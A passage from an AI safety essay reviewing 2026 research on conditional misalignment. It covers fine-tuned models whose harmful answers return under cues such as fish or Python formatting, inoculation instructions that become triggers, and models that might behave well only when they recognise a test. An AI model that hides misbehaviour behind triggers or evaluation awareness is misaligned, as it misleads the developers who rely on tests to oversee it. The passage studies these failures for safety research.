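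Developers therefore need some idea of what might go wrong, much as Armstrong's reader needed to know about the coup before patching it. They also need an instruction that the model will follow. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often failed to produce the unwanted trait, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers generated ten rewordings of one instruction and kept the most effective, which told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor".

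### Cues that bring the behaviour back

Bad behaviour that is confined to C can return in situations that resemble C. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied three ways to reduce emergent misalignment: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts to make the bad behaviour seem acceptable, as inoculation does. All three worked on the usual test questions, but the misbehaviour came back when the researchers added cues from the training examples.

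One experiment trained models on recipes that were ordinary for most dishes but contained a poisonous ingredient whenever the dish was fish. When poisoned recipes made up 20% of the examples, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. It gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry and 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, though neither question is about recipes.

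In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with helpful conversations. They then asked the usual questions, none of them about programming, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python text.

| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, no cue | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
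| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Developers who ran only the standard test would have concluded that even a model trained on 90% insecure code was nearly safe. Even after further training on 10,000 good examples, models could still pass the standard test but misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code.

With inoculation, the instruction became a trigger, and so did harmless instructions of a similar form. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that "You write secure code" could bring back misbehaviour in a model fine-tuned on insecure code. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to mark risky training examples with an invented word that ordinary prompts would never contain. Prompts that merely resembled the training prompts, such as one mentioning a "quarantine mode", still increased misalignment,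 and negating the original instruction often failed to prevent it.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. A prompt tends to bring back the suppressed behaviour more strongly when the model's internal activity just before it answers is closer to the activity that the original instruction produces. "You write secure code" and "You write insecure code" have opposite meanings but may produce similar activity. Developers might measure this similarity to find dangerous prompts before releasing a model.

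The developers intended the condition to be "this exact instruction is present", but the models therefore learned something more like "this resembles the training examples". Armstrong could state C precisely, whereas developers have to discover a trained model's condition by experiment, and that condition has no sharp boundary.

In other ways, language models are an easier case than Alice. Alice is completely indifferent to the not-C worlds, so nothing favours safe behaviour there. A language model has already learned from a wide range of human writing, and usually from training as a helpful assistant. When the cue is absent, it mostly behaves as it learned to earlier, which is why the rates in the third column are so low. The cue also has only a partial effect. GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers about three-quarters of the time when the cue was present, whereas an AI that maximised a faulty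 utility function would choose the harmful action whenever it scored higher.

The same broad concepts can also make matters worse. The insecure programs the model was trained on don't mention Nazis, but the model seems to connect the programs with a malicious character, and then behaves as that character would in other situations. A system without such concepts might have learned only to write bad code.

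Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation often eliminated misbehaviour when no cue was present and reduced it when one was. Triggered misbehaviour was generally rarer when the model trained on answers it had written itself, or on examples that included reasoning, but it did not disappear. These results matter in practice because, according to the same paper, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models.

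### Copying good answers across the boundary

Another method, from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), comes close to extending niceness without defining it. It records an inoculated model's answers when the instruction is absent, then trains the model to give the same answers when the instruction is present, so nobody has to specify what makes those answers good.

The method relies on three things that Armstrong's designers lack. The developers know the condition and can switch it on and off. They can also directly observe the model's good behaviour on the questions that matter. Most importantly, the right answer does not depend on the condition, whereas in the coup example it does. Good advice on making money is the same with or without an instruction about insecure code.

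Even for language models, developers must choose which triggers to train on. If they restore only the original instruction, the model might still respond to a paraphrase or to the opposite instruction. So the paper also tests the models with paraphrases, general instructions and indirect references to the character that the training created.

### When the condition is a test

Safety tests show only how a model behaves while it is being tested. A model that could recognise tests might behave well only during them.

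Suppose, using invented figures, that a model recognises 95% of tests and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests. It never misbehaves on requests it classifies as tests, and misbehaves on 10% of the rest. It would then misbehave in 0.5% of tests (5% × 10%) but 9.5% of real requests (95% × 10%). If developers made the tests realistic enough that the model recognised only half of them, the measured rate would rise to 5%, about half the true rate.

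A direct way to look for this is to give the model the same task with and without signs of a test and compare the results. As with the president's death, removing the obvious sign may not be enough, because smaller ones, such as an invented company name or a suspiciously convenient password, could still reveal that the task is a test.

Developers might instead try to make the model treat every request as a possible test. This works like the parent's random checks if the model cannot tell tests from real use. A model that can tell them apart might conclude that real people and emergencies are part of a simulation, much like the AI that suspected a cover-up.

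The misbehaviour that Dubiński and colleagues found can stay hidden even when a model doesn't recognise tests. Their standard questions didn't reveal it because those questions contained no fish, code or other reminders of the bad examples. Developers can look for this kind of failure by asking more varied questions, as the researchers did. More questions help much less with a model that recognises tests, because it can recognise the new questions as tests too.
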